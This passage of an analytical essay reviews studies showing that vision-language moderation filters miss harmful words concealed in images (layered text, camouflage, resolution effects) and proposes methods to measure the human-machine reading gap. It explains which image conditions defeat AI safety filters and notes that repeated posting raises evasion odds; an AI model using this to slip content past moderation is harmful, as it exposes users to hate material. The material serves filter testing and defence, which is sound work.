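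The team also gave a tenth of the images to a wider range of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which passed between 82 and 99 per cent of them. Each of the four Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering passed more images than its ordinary version. The sample is too small for differences of a few points to mean much, but there is no sign that longer reasoning helped. The test did not include newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

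The evidence that people can read SmuggleBench's images is weaker than the number of images suggests. If two out of three people tested can read an image, the share of all readers who can might be as low as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An appendix describes the text in some of the computer-made images as "imperceptible", which seems to conflict with the rule that people must be able to read it. Some of the images may therefore lie outside the gap region.

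### The same words in plain print

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included the missing control by testing twelve models on both camouflaged posts and versions that showed the same text in black on white. The test set, CamHarmTI, has over 4,500 posts in three styles. Each post pairs a sentence with a picture that hides a word, and the harm appears only when the viewer puts the two together. A harmless equivalent would be a post about the village hall with the word "closed" hidden in a photograph of the building.

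The strongest models read nearly all of the plain text, but recognition fell by more than 90 per cent on average in two of the three styles of concealment. The words were the same, so neither the vocabulary nor the language can explain the fall.

The control also shows how much of the moderation failure comes from concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 98.7 per cent of the plain texts but recognised the harm in only 68 per cent of those posts, so it missed 32 per cent even without concealment. In one concealed style, it read 0.3 per cent of the words and recognised the harm in 7.9 per cent of the posts, so it missed 92 per cent. Concealment therefore accounts for 60 percentage points of the failure in that style. This figure may be slightly too high, because the team had removed ambiguous posts and posts that models misjudged anyway, which tends to raise the plain-text scores.

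Models also flagged posts without reading the concealed word. In the same style, LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model, read 0.4 per cent of the concealed words but called 38.9 per cent of the posts harmful. It may have reacted to the visible sentence, or it may call many posts harmful whatever they contain. The main results include no harmless posts that could show which. An operator who saw only the verdicts would overestimate how much this model reads.

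Commercial image classifiers fail for a different reason. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested six classifiers and nine VLMs on hateful words and symbols, both plainly displayed and concealed in scenery. For the words, the share of images that each group flagged was:

| Filters | Plain words (%) | Concealed words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four commercial classifiers | 0–22 | 0–1 |
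| Two open classifiers | 65–70 | 3–21 |
| Four GPT and Gemini models | 83–100 | 1–3 |
| Five open VLMs | 9–74 | 0–2 |

The VLM figures are averages over three direct questions. Asking the models to work through the picture step by step raised one open VLM to 10 per cent and helped the others little or not at all.

The commercial classifiers missed most of the words even when nothing concealed them, so their low scores on the concealed words are weak evidence of how well they read. Operators who need to screen text usually pair such classifiers with OCR. The GPT and Gemini models flagged most of the plain words, so their failure to flag the concealed ones is much better evidence that they had trouble reading them. They also did poorly at naming concealed digits, where no model scored above 10 per cent. Reluctance to repeat offensive words therefore can't be the whole explanation.

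With only 23 plain images of words, one image changes a score by more than 4 points. The VLMs were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.

Many of the concealed words were hard for people too. Three members of the research team looked for messages from a known list. Of the 604 images that contained words, they recognised the message at once in 248, and in the other 356 only after the image had been altered, for example by blurring or shrinking it. The 248 images fit the gap region better. Even among these, no VLM flagged more than 7 per cent in response to the direct questions, so the main finding still holds.

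### Verdicts that depend on resolution

The same picture can get different verdicts at different sizes. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (Hua and West, 2026) tested eight VLMs on large words drawn with many small characters, using 20 English and 20 Chinese words, eight drawing styles, and ten image sizes.

For each model and style, they fitted a curve to the chance of detection, $p$, at each relative resolution, $r$:

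$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta r$$

The threshold, $-\alpha/\beta$, is the resolution at which the model detects 50 per cent of the words. When $\beta$ is negative, the model detects more than half of the words at resolutions below the threshold and fewer than half above it.

As resolution rose, detection fell significantly, and often sharply, in 37 of the 62 combinations of model and style that Hua and West could test, and rose significantly in none. The likely reason, as with layered text, is that the small characters become readable in a large image and compete with the large word.

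The thresholds varied so much between models that no single resolution would work for all of them. Some models stayed below 50 per cent at every size in most styles, and one model's results barely changed with size. English and Chinese words gave similar results, differing significantly in only 4.7 per cent of comparisons.

This means resizing affects moderation as well as an operator's costs. It might turn a miss into a detection, or the reverse, without any change to the model. A test of a filter should therefore use images at the size the live system gives the model.

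The thresholds are less certain. Hua and West asked each model whether the emotion in the image was positive, negative or neutral. They counted "negative" as a detection because the small characters were harmless, so a negative answer would normally require reading the large word. But a model can read a rude word and call it neutral. In one of their published samples, the model reported the characters correctly but answered "neutral", which counted as a failure. The study also had no human readers, so it doesn't show at which sizes people could read the words.

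In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in text-only filters, which ignore layout and therefore miss harmful content that people recognise.

### Viewers who know and viewers who do not

The people who confirmed that these images were readable usually knew there was something to find, which people scrolling through a feed often don't. CamHarmTI is unusual because it tested both kinds of viewer.

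In one study, 114 people looked at six posts, two in each style, and decided whether each was harmful. Nobody told them that the pictures might contain concealed words. They recognised the harm in 64 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the style and the device. In the other study, four people each searched 300 posts for concealed words and found them in 96 to 98 per cent of cases.

The warning may not explain all of the difference, because the tasks also differed. The uninformed viewers judged whether posts were harmful, while the informed ones looked for words. Someone can notice a word and still think the post harmless, or call a post harmful because of its visible sentence. All six posts in the study of uninformed viewers were harmful, so a person who answered "harmful" every time would have scored 100 per cent.

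The correction for guessing used in the crowding experiments gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone who noticed the word answered "harmful", and that viewers who missed it gave the same answer half of the time. Scores of 64 and 89 per cent would then mean that only 29 and 79 per cent of viewers, respectively, had noticed the word. The true rate of guessing is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative.

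The published percentages also don't match the number of participants. If 97 people on phones and 17 on desktop computers each judged two posts per style, none of the six scores would correspond to a whole number of answers, so some answers must be missing or excluded. The higher average score on phones is therefore weak evidence that a small screen makes concealed words easier to notice, even though shrinking an image can have that effect.

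Despite these problems, the distinction matters for estimating exposure. If a post would get $V$ views, the filter passes such posts with probability $m$, and a share $r$ of viewers notice the words, the expected number of views in which someone notices them is

$$N = V \times m \times r$$

With 10,000 potential views and a filter that misses 90 per cent of such posts, $N$ is 8,640 if viewers match the informed annotators' lowest score of 96 per cent. It is 5,760 if 64 per cent of viewers notice the words and 2,610 if 29 per cent do. A study that tests only informed viewers therefore gives an estimate of $N$ close to the upper limit.

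Real audiences include both informed and uninformed viewers. Cauberghs (2023), in *For the Lulz?*, a commentary on concealed hate images, writes that the messages "often go unnoticed" and work as an inside joke for those who see them. Sympathisers may know what to look for, while other people scroll past. A caption or comment can show uninformed viewers what to look for within minutes.

Low visibility also means that fewer people notice the words by accident and can report the post to the platform. If those who notice them are mostly the intended audience, they have little reason to complain. A concealed message could therefore reach relatively few people but stay online for longer.

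### From a test to a live system

Most of the models in these tests were general-purpose VLMs with a short prompt, but large platforms have reasons to use something else. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a video moderation system at ByteDance, which developed TikTok. They put the cost of processing a million videos at about $180 for their model and $3,444 to $4,830 for two commercial VLMs. They also found that commercial models sometimes refuse to describe harmful content. A refusal leaves the description empty, though an operator could respond by sending the video to a person.

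UNIVID writes a caption for each video. Staff trained it to do this using the company's own policies and some material that was visually disguised on purpose. This training gives it advantages over a general model with a two-line prompt, but its language model has about 7 billion parameters, and a smaller version makes the main decisions. A live filter may be better trained on the rules than the models in the academic tests but no better at reading text.

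Live systems also have more than one chance to catch a post. UNIVID combines its captions with OCR, titles and separate risk signals. A decision model then gives a verdict, and another model compares the video with about 100,000 past violations labelled by human moderators. Another component can learn to recognise a new trend from fewer than 50 examples. In simulations, the new system reduced leakage from 0.255 to 0.146 per cent. Leakage measures the violations that get through, weighted by how often people view them.

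That figure is far below the failure rates in the academic tests, but the two are not comparable. Leakage covers all violations in ordinary traffic, most of which conceal nothing, whereas SmuggleBench consists entirely of difficult cases. A filter could miss every concealed message and still have low leakage if such messages were rare. Leakage also counts only recognised violations, so it omits messages that human reviewers overlook.

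Extra layers help only if they fail on different images. Two independent layers that each miss 90 per cent of concealed words would together miss 81 per cent, but if both miss the same ones, they would still miss 90 per cent. Several parts of UNIVID depend on the same captioning model, including the search for past violations, which compares captions. If the caption describes a forest and leaves out the words in it, the search will look for past cases about forests. OCR, titles and user comments are better safeguards because their errors have different causes.

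The order of the layers also matters. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a system for a video platform in which a light model discards low-risk videos and a stronger VLM examines the rest. If the light model forwards a share $a$ of the harmful videos and the VLM catches a share $b$ of those, the system catches a share $ab$ of all harmful videos. If $a$ is 10%, the system can catch at most 10% of them, however well the VLM reads. Testing the VLM alone would not reveal this limit.

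Users can supply text that the software fails to read. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLM moderator at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model receives video frames, titles, transcribed speech, OCR text and user comments. If a comment spells out a concealed word, the model receives that word in plain text. User reports and complaints also provide new training examples, and the team can update the moderator daily. In a live comparison, the system cut the rate of user reports by 20 per cent.

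This feedback depends on people noticing the message and objecting to it. A fall in reports can mean that fewer harmful videos get through, but it is weak evidence about videos whose message most viewers miss. Such a video might end up among the approved training examples if a reviewer also missed the message. Platforms don't always act on reports, either. An article in the Sun Journal describes AI-made antisemitic images on X in 2023, two of which stayed online after researchers reported them. This example concerns X's handling of reports rather than concealed text.

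Companies are giving automated systems more of this work. Meta announced in a newsroom post, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that it would rely less on outside contractors, and described AI as suited to areas where offenders keep changing their tactics. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had begun testing tools built on large language models. People will still write the policies and evaluate the systems, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). But if fewer people look at posts directly, moderation will depend more on what the models can read.

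### Concealed messages in real use

People do post such images. *Propaganda for Fun*, a report by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, shows concealed slogans and symbols from Telegram, Gab, X, TikTok and 4chan. It traces organised encouragement of the practice on 4chan to around September 2023, and Cauberghs documented similar images from the same forum that autumn. SmuggleBench includes 1,100 images collected from the web, though some are hard to read for ordinary reasons, such as handwriting or very small print, rather than because someone deliberately concealed the text.

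There is less evidence that such images got past a filter. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which carried a concealed portrait. The rental company said the messages had been discreet enough to pass its filters. ADL does not describe those filters, which may have involved people, and the concealed element was a picture, not text. Social networks had not yet removed the images that researchers found there. The platforms may have failed to read the message, read it and judged it acceptable, or never checked the post with a model that could read images.

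None of these sources estimates how common concealed messages are, and the figures that platforms publish don't either. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed about 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and that automated systems caught 178 million of them, or 97 per cent. That share excludes harmful videos that no filter read and no user reported, because TikTok didn't remove them. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's later checks of its automated decisions in Europe confirmed 97.6 per cent as correct, but that figure covers only the decisions the company checked.

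## Whether the failures are systematic

Platforms do not publish how much readable text their filters miss, so anyone judging the threat has to consider what kind of failures occur. Occasional, unrelated failures would be a small problem, because a second model would catch most of what the first missed. Systematic failures would be worse, but "systematic" can mean three things.

Failures are shared if models of different sizes and from different companies fail on the same images. They are predictable if a measurable property of an image, such as the height of its letters, shows in advance whether a model will fail. They are lasting if new generations of models fail where the old ones did. Failures can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, every model this year might fail to read tiny print that all of next year's models can read, and one company's models might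 have a weakness for a decade that no other company's models share.

### The argument for a systematic threat

The argument has five premises:

1. Under some image conditions, people read reliably.
2. Models fail together under those conditions.
3. It is possible to predict which conditions these are.
4. Filters let through text that they cannot read.
5. Developers repair such failures more slowly than other people discover them.

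The argument depends on all five conditions. If models did not fail on the same text, an operator could add a second model to catch what the first missed. If the failures were unpredictable, anyone hoping to exploit them would have to find each one by trial and error, leaving a record of blocked posts. If failures could be fixed quickly, discovering one would be useful only briefly.

The safest premise is that people can read the text. In the layered-text experiment by İncidelen and colleagues, people transcribed both texts perfectly in 96 per cent of the large images. *IllusionCAPTCHA* proposes a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from programs, based on pictures with concealed content. It reports that 87 per cent of participants passed at the first attempt, compared with 48 per cent for ordinary text CAPTCHAs taken from websites. These two percentages are consistent with a group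 of only 23 people, who chose from a list of answers instead of transcribing anything.

All these readers knew they had a task to solve. People who came across concealed words without warning noticed them less often, so the premise that people can read this text holds for viewers who stop and look but is weaker for those who scroll past. Some studies also assume human legibility without testing it. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) laid visible patterns over photographs, and the accuracy of every model they tested at naming the object fell by more than 50 percentage points. They describe the pictures as still easy for people, but they didn't test this and recommend human testing. Without human scores, results like these can't establish that an image is in the gap region.

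### Whether models fail together

Two models can both read 75 per cent of a set of images and still fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart. It measures whether two observers, human or machine, fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of items that the two observers get right, then

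$$\kappa = \frac{q - q_0}{1 - q_0}, \qquad q_0 = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $q$ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and $q_0$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

Suppose that two models try to transcribe 100 shop signs. Model A reads 80 of them and model B reads 70. If their errors were unrelated, both would read about 56 signs and both would miss about 6, so they would agree on 62. Suppose that in fact both read 65 and both miss 15, so they agree on 80. Then

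$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = 0.47$$

An operator who ran both models would miss 15 signs instead of the 6 that unrelated errors would give.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with human observers on altered pictures of objects. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and the network ResNet-50. Networks' errors were much more consistent with each other, reaching 0.793 on line drawings for two networks of quite different design. They note that combining such networks helps less than one would hope, because combinations work best when their members make different errors.

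Those networks had all learned from the same collection of photographs, which may explain much of their agreement. Newer models make errors somewhat more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies with people of 0.15 to 0.45. In the silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi, four commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched people's errors about as well as people matched each other's. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy typically reached 78 per cent of that level. This is mildly good news for filters, because an image that people also fail to recognise is outside the region where people succeed and machines fail.

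*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that error consistency can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. In the shop-sign example it could not exceed 0.74, because model B misses at least ten signs that model A reads. The estimates are also noisy, and even with 400 trials the 95 per cent confidence interval can be 0.2 wide. In the paper's reanalysis of earlier results, the difference between people and machines held up, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

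Error consistency is least useful in the gap region. If a person reads every image and a model reads 5 per cent of them, $\kappa$ is exactly 0, whatever the reason for the model's failures. If two models both read nothing, $\kappa$ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in the layered-text experiment, where all six models, given the plain prompt, missed the soft text in every large image. $\kappa$ is undefined for every pair of models on those images, even though they all failed on the same ones.

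A simple count of failing models works better in such cases. Those six models came from three companies, so the failure is not specific to one developer's design. Size made little difference in the SmuggleBench results, where four Qwen3-VL models, ranging from 8 to 235 billion parameters, each transcribed about 30 per cent of the images. Because these models belong to one family and may have learned from similar data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies.

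The main reason to doubt that the failures are systematic is that a very hard test makes all models look alike. They differ a good deal on easier material, such as characters hidden in textures or fragmented objects. There is good evidence that models share a failure on superimposed text, but not on unusual text in general.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that error consistency is also limited because it ignores what the wrong answer was. This can matter a great deal for a filter. If two models return different transcriptions, an operator can tell that something is wrong and could send the image to a person, but the models seem to confirm each other if they both return the same wrong transcription.

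Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 usually return the same thing on layered text. Gemini transcribed the sharp text exactly in 96.3 per cent of the large images and Claude in 98.7 per cent, so both must have done so in at least 95 per cent of them. A cross-check between the two would therefore have found agreement on nearly every large image and missed the soft text each time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in text-only multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the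 same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. If reading errors are similarly correlated, the failures that remain as models improve will be harder to catch with a second model.

Part of that result may have harmless causes. Some questions in large test sets have faulty answer keys, so two good models that both answer such a question correctly count as sharing an error. Good models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option.

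There is a little evidence of the same kind for images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents cases in which three separately trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the picture. These cases are selected illustrations, so they show that such agreement happens but not how often.

### Whether anyone can predict the failures

Human visual limits, which vision scientists have measured well, can forecast only one edge of the gap region, where people can read text and safety filters cannot. The model's own limits set the other edge.

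Suppose someone posts a sharp photograph of the cake-sale notice, and the filter shrinks it to 924 pixels across. A person viewing the original photograph at the notice's actual size from 40 centimetres away can read letters down to about 0.6 millimetres high. On clean charts, most of the models tested in *Hawkeye* read well down to a letter height of about 5 pixels, a limit that could not have been worked out from what is known about the eye. On the shrunken notice, 5 pixels corresponds to 1.1 millimetres. Letters between 0.6 and 1.1 millimetres high could therefore be in the gap region. From 80 centimetres, the human limit rises to 1.2 millimetres and the region disappears.

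How hard people find an image also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will miss it inside the region. For example, when the two halves of a word overlapped, the words that models never recognised were as easy for people as the rest. The low error consistencies between people and older networks also support this. An operator who tested the filter only on posts that readers found hard would miss the most important failures, which are on posts that people read easily.

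Measurements of the image itself predict failures better. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) found that VLMs' ability to read a single word changed sharply over a small range of contrast between text and background. Contrast is therefore a useful predictor for any one model, but the range differed between models, so a tester would have to measure it again after each change of model.

Resolution is harder to use as a predictor, because shrinking an image makes small print harder for models to read but makes the soft letters in layered text easier to read. A rule such as "larger images are safer" would therefore work for a scanned contract but not for layered text. A better forecast would probably require measuring at least the number of pixels or tokens per letter and the amount of finer detail in the same place. None of the studies described here fits such a rule to one group of models and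 tests it on another.

For a known kind of image, testers can often predict whether a change will help or hurt a model, but not the threshold at which the model will fail. A rough idea of where to look may be enough for someone trying to find a failure, but an operator who wants to rule failures out needs the thresholds.

### Whether filters pass what they cannot read

A filter that receives only a transcript will, almost by definition, let through text that the transcript misses. This is less true of systems that combine several signals, which can block a post without reading its words.

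The premise is also too weak in one respect. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) found that VLMs can recognise text in an image but fail to use it when answering a question, and that they need more pixels to use text than to recognise it. Within some range of sizes, therefore, a model would transcribe a sentence correctly if asked, but would answer a question about the image as if the sentence were not there. A filter that asks the model only for a verdict could fail throughout this range, even though a transcription test would place the images outside the gap region.

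The same paper reports that letting the model reason before it answers removes the difference, because the model then puts what it has read into words. This can't help with text the model never recognised, which may be why longer reasoning did not improve results on SmuggleBench.

### CAPTCHAs as a long test of persistence

VLMs have existed for only a few years, which is too short to show whether a failure lasts. CAPTCHAs provide a much longer record of text that people could read but programs could not.

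von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, define one as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs cannot. They had introduced the idea in 2000, and Yahoo used one of their designs, a distorted word, to stop programs from opening email accounts in bulk. They saw benefits in either outcome. As long as no program could read the words, websites had a working test, and if someone wrote such a program, they would have solved a useful problem in artificial intelligence.

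They also noted that nobody can prove a program must fail a test that people pass, because the human brain, seen as a mechanism, is itself a program that passes. The same reasoning applies to every image in the gap region, so none of these failures is permanent in principle.

Some early tests were soon broken. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA* describes a program that identified the word in Yahoo's test 92 per cent of the time. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) provides more general evidence. To read a test, a program first has to find each character, which is called segmentation, and then recognise it. Chellapilla and colleagues tested recognition alone, using single characters under seven kinds of distortion or clutter, from mild to extreme. The human participants were 44 employees of a software company. For each experiment, a convolutional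 network learned from 90,000 examples.

The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments, and its advantage was greatest on the hardest images. At one level of distortion, people did poorly while the network still recognised more than 99.5 per cent of the characters. Increasing the distortion therefore made characters unreadable to people before it defeated the network, and for single characters the gap region had almost disappeared. The comparison favours the network because it was trained on exactly these distortions, but anyone attacking a CAPTCHA could train a network in the same way.

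Segmentation was still difficult for machines, and Chellapilla and colleagues advised designers to rely on that difficulty. Layered text poses a similar problem today, since models can read each text alone but fail to separate the two. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) also warned, in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, that CAPTCHAs were becoming harder for users while attackers were getting better at breaking them.

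Eight years later, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the separate segmentation step by using a single network to read the whole string from the whole image. They built it to read house numbers for Google's maps, then trained a similar network on distorted text from reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA service. The second network correctly transcribed 99.8 per cent of the hardest category. Tech Monitor's *Google builds algorithm that solves its own CAPTCHAs* quotes Google's product manager for reCAPTCHA, who concluded that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough".

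General-purpose models took about another decade to match that specialised network. *IllusionCAPTCHA* tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and a Gemini model of the same period on text CAPTCHAs from real websites. When asked directly, they solved 73 to 77 per cent of the simplest ones, but only 23 to 37 per cent of those with both visual noise and overlapping letters.

By the middle of 2026 the leading models had no trouble with this kind of task. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, had eight models operate a web page and solve ten types of CAPTCHA, one of which was text:

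| Model | Text solved (%) | Average for the other nine types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 98 | 54 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83 | 13 |
| Qwen-Max | 56 | 4 |
| GLM-5V | 42 | 13 |

The other types involve actions such as dragging a piece into place or restoring a scrambled picture, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in reasoning and precise movement. The two studies used different CAPTCHAs, so they show the change from 2024 to 2026 only approximately. Models also no longer all fail on distorted text, since some read all of it, while others read about half.

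Programs built to read distorted text thus failed for roughly 13 years, and general-purpose models failed for longer. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) argues that models will eventually solve any fixed type of challenge, because developers can train a model to do any task for which people can label examples on a large scale.

### Whether current failures will last

The record for concealed and layered text is much shorter. GPT-4o and the older Gemini model failed every illusion test in *IllusionCAPTCHA*. Two years later, newer models from the same companies still could not read the soft layer in the experiment by İncidelen and colleagues. The two studies used different images, and the answer options in the earlier one were designed to mislead models, so its 100% failure rate may exaggerate how little they saw. Still, this type of failure appears to have persisted across at least one change of model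 generation. No one has yet published a test of layered text on the generation that includes GPT-6.

Other visual errors have disappeared faster. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures, half of them film scenes with complicated social situations. The older models often overlooked, misidentified or invented objects. The newest almost never did, and their descriptions were about as accurate as the best human ones.

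Murlidaran and Eckstein found one remaining difference when they covered about a third of each picture at a time and recorded how much the descriptions changed. Models sometimes depended on different parts of the picture than people did, even though the models described the full picture well. Models can therefore match human accuracy on ordinary images while using different evidence. They may fail on images where that evidence is missing or misleading, though the study did not test reading.

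How long a failure lasts probably depends on its cause. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) examined why 15 VLMs that read text well often fail to identify how it looks. For most visual properties, the results suggested that the cause was gaps in the training data, which developers can fill. For one property, the cause seemed to be a limit of the models' architecture, which would take longer to change. Nobody has done the same analysis for layered text.

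No study has measured either of the two speeds that the last premise compares. Evidence from CAPTCHAs suggests that the answer depends on whether repairing a filter means teaching it to read one known style or every style that people can read. Chellapilla and colleagues describe how programmers trained a new recogniser for each website's design, with recognition rates of 80 to 95 per cent. A repair for one known style can be quick if someone has examples of it. Reading every style that people can read took far longer, and a filter needs to come closer to that ability because new styles are easy to invent. The premise is therefore plausible for new styles and doubtful for any style common enough for an operator to collect examples.

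### Image spam

Email filters faced their own version of the problem in the mid-2000s. Many of them judged a message by its words, so senders of junk mail began to put the words in a picture. Filter makers added OCR, and some senders responded by distorting the text, much as CAPTCHA designers did. (CAPTCHAs were part of the same struggle, since they made it harder for spammers to open new accounts.)

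Filter makers could also detect image spam without reading the text, by using the sender's record, technical features of the picture file, and the arrival of nearly identical pictures in many inboxes at once. Image spam declined within a few years, well before Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a network could read heavily distorted text.

This history is evidence against the premise that filters pass what they cannot read, but only for content sent in bulk. A spammer has to reach many inboxes, and filters can detect the message by its volume. A single post from an established account offers far fewer clues of that kind, and its followers may spread it without making copies.

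### Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs fails

In a CAPTCHA, the defender makes the difficult text and the attacker runs the software that reads it. In moderation these roles are reversed, so better machine reading, which ruined the text CAPTCHA, helps filters read what users post.

The website can also choose its tests, and Von Ahn and colleagues point out that it can switch to others if a program learns to solve the current ones. The operator of a filter must deal with whatever people post. A CAPTCHA program generates each image from known text, so it can supply as many labelled examples as anyone wants. Posts arrive without labels, and an operator whose filter misses a concealed word may never learn that it was there. The argument in *Perceptual Gaps* that models will learn any task depends on having labelled examples.

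Repetition works differently too. Von Ahn and colleagues explain that a website can turn a small difference between people and programs into a large one by repeating the test. A program that passes 10 per cent of the time will pass twice in a row only 1 per cent of the time. In moderation, repetition favours the person posting. If a filter catches 90 per cent of posts of some kind and its errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

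$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$$

Platforms can limit this by suspending accounts after a few violations. If the failures are predictable, though, the first attempt may be enough.

A filter, however, has more time to succeed than a program trying to solve a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA only has to defeat programs that exist when the visitor answers it. A post may stay online for years, so an operator can run a newer model over old posts and remove those the earlier one missed, although most of their audience may have seen them by then.

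## How to measure where human and machine reading part

A threshold measured on one filter is a poor guide to another's, because thresholds depend on the model, the size at which it receives images, and the prompt. Operators who want to know what readable text their own filter misses have to test that filter. They can use the method from vision science of varying a property of the text in steps, showing the same images to people and to the model, and finding the level at which each begins to fail.

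### Choosing what to vary

A sensible first step is to test properties whose human limits vision scientists have already measured. If volunteers' results fall far from the published values, something is probably wrong with the screen, the viewing distance or the instructions.

| Property | Unit for people | Unit for the model | Human reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter size | Degrees | Pixels or tokens per letter | Acuity limit near 0.08 degrees |
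| Letter spacing | Degrees, centre to centre | Pixels, centre to centre | About 0.08 degrees at the point of gaze |
| Contrast | Ratio measured on the screen | Ratio calculated from pixel values | Depends on size and blur |
| Frequency content | Cycles per letter and per degree | Cycles per letter and per image | Reading speed levels off near 1.4 cycles per letter |

The words in the test pictures should be harmless. Offensive words can make a model refuse and volunteers uncomfortable, and they make it hard to tell whether a model failed to read a word or read it and judged it acceptable. But a filter that returns only a verdict will pass every harmless word, whether or not it can read the word. One solution is to add a temporary rule, such as "block any picture that mentions a vegetable", and put vegetable names in half of the pictures, so that the verdict depends on whether the filter read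 the word. The pictures also have to go through the same resizing as real posts.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports such a test on models only. Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes at ten sizes, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels high, on plain grey images of four sizes. Seven current models tried to read 20 codes at each combination of letter size and image size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half of the codes at a letter height of 4.2 pixels on the smallest image but needed 12.0 pixels on the largest, mainly because the service shrinks large images. The results show where each model fails but not whether a person would have succeeded.

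### The psychometric function

A psychometric function gives the chance of a correct answer at each level $x$ of a property. The general form used by Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, allows for lucky guesses and careless mistakes:

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

$F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the chance of a correct answer when the text is invisible, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is the chance of a wrong answer when the text is perfectly clear. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) describe $F$ by its threshold and width in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*. The threshold is the level at which $F$ reaches 0.5, and the width is the distance between the levels at which it reaches 0.05 and 0.95.

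The task determines the guess rate, which is 0.25 with four answer options. Vohra and Xu used five-character codes drawn from a set of 22 characters, so the chance of guessing a whole code is about one in five million.

Lapses are harder to deal with. People blink or mistype, and a model may return an empty or badly formatted answer. Wichmann and Hill show that a single lapse can distort the fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes one mistake in the easiest block, on the last trial. If the curve has to approach 100 per cent, that mistake is almost impossible under the original fit, so the new fit is flatter and the slope drops from 1.05 to 0.56. When the fit allows a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.06.

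Letting the lapse rate vary can still leave some bias in the estimates. Prins tried to replicate Wichmann and Hill's claim that it makes them essentially unbiased, but still found systematic errors in thresholds and slopes. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, shows three functions with different lapse rates that fit the same data about equally well. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by including plenty of very easy items, because almost every mistake on them must be a lapse.

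Some data do not follow an S-shaped curve. Two OpenAI models in the test by Vohra and Xu misread some of the large codes at one setting, and for three combinations of model and image size the researchers could give only a range instead of a fitted threshold. Layered text can also depart from the curve, because enlarging the image can make a model read it less accurately. Plotting the raw percentages before fitting a curve will reveal such cases.

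### A formula for the gap region

Let $H(x)$ be the accuracy of people and $M(x)$ that of the model under image conditions $x$. The gap region is then

$$G = \{x : H(x) \geq 0.95 \ \text{and}\ M(x) \leq 0.50\}$$

The operator should choose the two limits before seeing the results. If only one property varies, and both people and the model read better as it increases, the region runs from the level at which people reach 95 per cent to the level at which the model reaches 50 per cent. If the model reaches 50 per cent at a lower level than people reach 95 per cent, there is no such region.

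Suppose an operator tests letter height with 1,200 pictures, 200 at each of six heights, each containing a different common word. Forty readers transcribe 30 pictures each, five at every height, so each picture has one reader. They sit where one pixel of the picture covers 0.02 degrees. The filter shrinks all 1,200 pictures, as it would any post, and transcribes them. These are the invented results, as the number of words read correctly out of 200:

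| Letter height (pixels) | People | Filter |
|---|---|---|
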